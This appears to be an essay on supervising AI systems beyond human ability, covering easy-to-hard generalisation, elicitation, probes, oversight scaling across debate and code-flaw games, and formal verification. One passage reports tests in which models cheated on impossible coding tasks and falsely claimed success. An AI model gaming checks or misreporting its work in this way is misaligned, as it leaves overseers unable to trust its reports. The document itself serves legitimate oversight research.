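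A supervisor deciding whether to rely on a model's answer needs to know the model's accuracy, which can be low even when recovery is known to be high. If the untrained model solves 2% of the problems, the easy-trained model 10% and the hard-trained model 12%, recovery is 80%, but nine out of ten of the easy-trained model's answers are wrong.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for research on AI safety. It distinguishes the true task, which people want done, from a training proxy, which is easier to supervise. In its example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty reliably, a model could excel at the proxy without improving at the true task. Researchers couldn't tell this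 from the model's scores, because they would have no way to score the true task.

Some failures can be detected without labels. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's answers are consistent, for instance across many versions of a question. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass the check.

### Drawing out knowledge or teaching it

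A few third-grade questions can't contain the science needed for a college exam, so if they help a model pass one, they must be drawing out knowledge it gained from human writing in pretraining. No such writing exists for mathematics that no person has done, so easy supervision might have no knowledge to draw out.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how this kind of supervision depends on pretraining. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, taking 154 versions of one and 317 of the other saved at different points in pretraining. They trained these versions on labels from models with about 1 billion parameters, which marked which replies were more helpful or less harmful. Early versions did not outperform their supervisors, but later ones did, and their performance then levelled off. How well a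 simple classifier could read the relevant concept from a model's internal activations was a good predictor of success.

One would expect that pattern if supervision draws out existing knowledge, but the study's design favours it. Yao and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen model, so the training could use what the model had already learned but add little to it. They also studied weak labels rather than easy ones and didn't test mathematics.

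Elicitation can't draw out a concept that the model doesn't connect with the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels data without human help by searching for answers that are consistent with one another according to the model. The researchers gave it pairs of poems and secretly counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate the sun with quality in poems. A few labelled examples could have corrected this, but people can't provide such examples for work they can't judge.

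A model trained on human writing can still exceed human ability. The same paper tested models on guessing the gender of a blog's author, a task at which pretrained models are far better than people. The models learned this skill by predicting a large amount of text, so nobody had to demonstrate it. Burns and colleagues found something similar with images when they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a newer model that had never seen a label. The newer model became much more accurate than AlexNet. Easy or weak supervision can therefore draw out abilities that people never showed the model, if it acquired them some other way.

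A model can acquire them through reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about how much it adds. Some argue that RLVR only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training on solvable parts of a problem lets the model build chains of reasoning that were previously absent.

The two views are hard to separate by counting solved problems. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the problem in about 0.1% of attempts and has a 78% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. This looks like a new ability, although the model could already do every step. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a more controlled design, in which a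 known set of rules generates all the pretraining data and a program can check every step, so researchers can tell whether a strategy was present before reinforcement learning began.

How far supervision on easy problems could extend to harder work depends on what makes that work harder. If it only requires longer chains of familiar steps, making each step more reliable may be enough. If it requires an idea that appears neither in pretraining nor in the easy problems, supervision on those problems can't supply it.

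### When easy examples draw out the wrong thing

Even if the model knows the right answer, easy examples may teach it to report something else. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* with a linear probe on a model's internal activations. They trained the probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge harder material. This comes close to directly testing whether the model represents truth the same way at every level of difficulty.

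On politicians' statements from a fact-checking site, the probe and nearly all the other methods tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. In another test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a GSM8K problem from two options. When the prompt included a character agreeing with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding stray punctuation or changing the tense did much less harm.

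The easy-trained probe did well on one task, ranking a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B. That was better than the unsupervised methods did when nearly all their training examples were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked the safe sequence higher only 67% of the time.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. Every easy-to-hard or unsupervised method was about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. The mixture is artificial, and they tested prompts and probes but not fine-tuning, so other kinds of easy training may do better. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a model's confidence as a sign that it is within its tested range.

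### From mathematics to other tasks

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if it does not. A mathematical proof is one of their examples of a crisp task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Supervision is hard when human judgment is systematically wrong, such as in deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model.

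Models have become good at writing, a fuzzy task, but this is weak evidence that training on more and more checkable tasks will eventually improve performance on fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly well, so the improvement probably comes from direct feedback on similar work. They support this with reasoning rather than an experiment, and it doesn't rule out some transfer from mathematics.

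Other evidence suggests that a curve measured on one task poorly predicts results on another. Burns and colleagues used a small model to supervise GPT-4 on standard language tests and typically recovered about half of the performance gap, or nearly 80% with a better training method. They recovered much less when the task was to predict which ChatGPT replies people prefer. Two changes to the training raised that figure to about 30–40%, but one of them used the true labels to decide when to stop training.

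*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compares four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. When the stronger system is 400 Elo points ahead, the estimated success rate of oversight is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a war game. These games involve no training on easier problems, so the figures don't measure easy-to-hard transfer. But they show that the success of oversight can vary widely between tasks, even when the gap in general ability is the same.

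Even when a task can be checked, checking can take too long to be practical. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft or engine part whose aerodynamics engineers can test in a simulation. Each detailed simulation takes hours, so they could check one design but not the thousands a model might produce during training.

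Many judgments outside mathematics also depend on combining uncertain evidence. No single experiment can show that a model is safe in the way that a valid proof settles a theorem. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is under one in 100,000. If there is also a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the risk rises to about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be common when copies of one model do most of the research. A supervisor could check every study correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion by treating their errors as independent.

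Errors may also become harder to find. Training a model to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes they notice. Some models pretend to have solved tasks that have no honest solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The researchers knew that these tasks were impossible, but someone supervising work on unsolved problems would not know that.

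### What supervisors could do with a known curve

Supervisors can learn something about the next level by pretending that they can't label the highest levels they actually understand. Suppose people can reliably label levels 1 to 6. They train models on the lower levels only, then measure accuracy on the levels they held out. These results are invented:

| Training levels | One level above | Two levels above | Three levels above |
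|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 97% | 93% | 81% |
| 1–3 | 96% | 91% | 74% |
| 1–4 | 95% | 88% | – |
| 1–5 | 94% | – | – |

If the work requires 90% accuracy, the results support relying on a model one level above its training but not three. Two levels above, accuracy met the requirement at first but fell below it as the problems became harder, so the top row alone would have suggested a limit of two levels. A model trained on all six levels might therefore score about 93% at level 7, but probably less than 90% at level 8. This is still extrapolation, but by one level from four measurements instead of by 11 grades from two.

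Checking a strict accuracy requirement takes a large test, because even a model that makes no mistakes on 300 problems could have a true error rate as high as about 1%. The test should also come after any training against a verifier or human reviewers, because that training can change which errors remain.

A limit on the difficulty gap is useful only if supervisors can tell how much harder a new problem is than the training problems. This is easy for generated arithmetic, where the number of steps is known, but not for research problems. Estimating difficulty with item response theory requires knowing which answers are right, and people can't rate the difficulty of a problem they don't understand. A model might answer a level 9 problem that looks like level 7 as confidently as it would a real level 7 problem. When the gap is uncertain, the cautious choice is to treat the problem as outside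 the tested range.

Held-out difficulty levels also lie within human knowledge, so they can't show whether something changes beyond it. Bowkis and colleagues propose two closer substitutes. In one, non-experts supervise work that experts then grade. This reproduces the gap in ability, but the model may have read the experts' work in pretraining. The other uses problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. There are more such problems for older models, but results from those models might not apply to newer ones.

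Adding intermediate levels can keep each gap within the tested distance. Burns and colleagues did this in chess with a series of increasingly large models, each supervising the next, and it was their best method there. Intermediate levels also help in RLVR because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most need new kinds of reasoning give no reward. But each added step brings more risk. If ten steps each have an independent 5% chance of a serious, unnoticed error, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. Supervisors therefore need a check at each level that doesn't depend entirely on the model from the level below.

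A proof that passes formal checking can be trusted however wide the difficulty gap is. The remaining weak point is whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose somebody wants a proof that no two positive whole numbers a and b satisfy a² = 2b². If the formal version uses "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean, then a = b = 0 disproves it in one line. Lean would be right to accept the disproof, but the disproof doesn't answer the intended question. This mistake is easy to see, but a similar one would be much harder to find in a statement that relies on hundreds of technical definitions, especially if a model had written them.

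The same problem arises when people use formal methods to check software. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies a related approach, in which a powerful system proves to a much weaker verifier that it carried out a long computation correctly. The verifier needs a description of the computation but doesn't have to repeat it. The paper leaves open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to do. For many of the questions that matter most in oversight, such as whether a model's advice is honest, nobody has yet written a formal statement that a program could check.
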